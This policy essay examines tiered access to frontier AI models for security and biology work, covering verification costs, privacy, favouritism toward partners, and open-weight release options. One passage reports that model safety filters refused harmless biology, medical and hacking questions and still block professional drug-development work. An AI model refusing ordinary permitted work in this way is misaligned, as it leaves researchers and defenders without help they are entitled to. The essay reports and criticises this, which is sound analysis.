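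Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the harsher criticism that the June withdrawal was arbitrary and perhaps a punishment for Anthropic's attempt to limit military uses of Claude. That is only a suspicion, but the government can't easily refute it while the rules are secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise. Officials could keep the dangerous details of their tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

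### What do tiers cost honest users?

Tiers can exclude the defenders who most need help. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent example or reference from its work. A firm less than a year old can't meet the first requirement, however good its staff. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about academic research, where structured access could entrench existing inequalities.

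People in poorer countries may have even less chance of getting access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. That is a reasonable precaution, but it could exclude an honest company because of its country's government.

The best reply is that most defenders don't need the restricted tiers. Fable 5.1 lets ordinary customers look for software flaws, but not develop exploits for them. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A hospital with no security staff can hire an approved firm, which uses the model on the hospital's behalf and delivers a report or repaired code.

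Finding flaws is also often easier than fixing them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Open-source projects and poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure struggle to install fixes consistently, so money and staff might help them more than a better model. This argument is weaker in countries where no approved firm works.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and OpenAI's checks include government ID, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. A researcher investigating a government's spyware might have good reasons not to give a foreign company a passport and a month of conversations.

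Only people who want sensitive functions have to make this trade, which limits the damage. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would keep business customers' data on storage they control, with automated monitoring. But the system is meant for organizations, so it wouldn't help a researcher working alone.

The checks aren't foolproof either. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. Bruce Ivins could have passed an identity check. As with Mill's register of poisons, much of the benefit is that the police would know whom to look for, and knowing that won't deter someone who expects to die.

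Developers may favour their partners. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models, while newcomers face an in-depth review involving the American government. Some members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Choosing them makes sense because so many people depend on their software, but a smaller competitor might still see favouritism.

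Shevlane proposes taking some of the decisions away from developers. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and a shared platform could host models from many laboratories and employ experts to decide who gets what kind of access. Such a platform would also help universities that can't afford to run their own controlled service. The American experience suggests that government involvement won't make access fairer if the criteria are secret, so applicants would need published rules and someone independent to hear appeals.

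False refusals are the most common drawback. Fable 5 met a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it sent some biology, chemistry and hacking questions to an earlier model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic has since improved the filters, and reports that the biology filters now react 85% less often to harmless medical and elementary questions and that the hacking filters interrupt users of its programming assistant about 60% less often.

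Those are large improvements, but without the original rates we can't tell how many honest questions the filters still block. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable models still block professional work in biology and drug development.

Tiers partly remedy false refusals, because a verified scientist can get an answer that the filter would withhold from a stranger. But verification also goes wrong. After a fault in its process, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed check, so a wrongly rejected applicant may have no one to appeal to.

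### Which open releases can tiers accommodate?

Tiers don't require a ban on open weights. A developer could publish the weights of any model that would be safe for the public even after somebody removed its safeguards. OpenAI tried to establish that gpt-oss met this standard. Many of the small models that people run at home would meet it, as would most specialized biology models.

A developer could also publish a version of a stronger model without its dangerous knowledge and offer the full version only as a hosted service. The modular training that Roland and colleagues tested would make this easier if it works on much larger models. Where the danger is hacking, the developer could instead publish the complete weights after defenders have had time to use the model.

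Under a tiered system, a model that is too dangerous for the public can't be released openly if nobody can remove its dangerous abilities. Giving the weights only to approved researchers is a risky compromise, as the LLaMA leak showed. Supporters of open weights who want every model published immediately would therefore have to give up that demand for the most dangerous models.

Governments also have limited power to make developers comply. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the American government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

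American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. A tier that lasts only six months could still help against hacking, but a tier for the most dangerous biology would have to last for years, and that would require China's cooperation.
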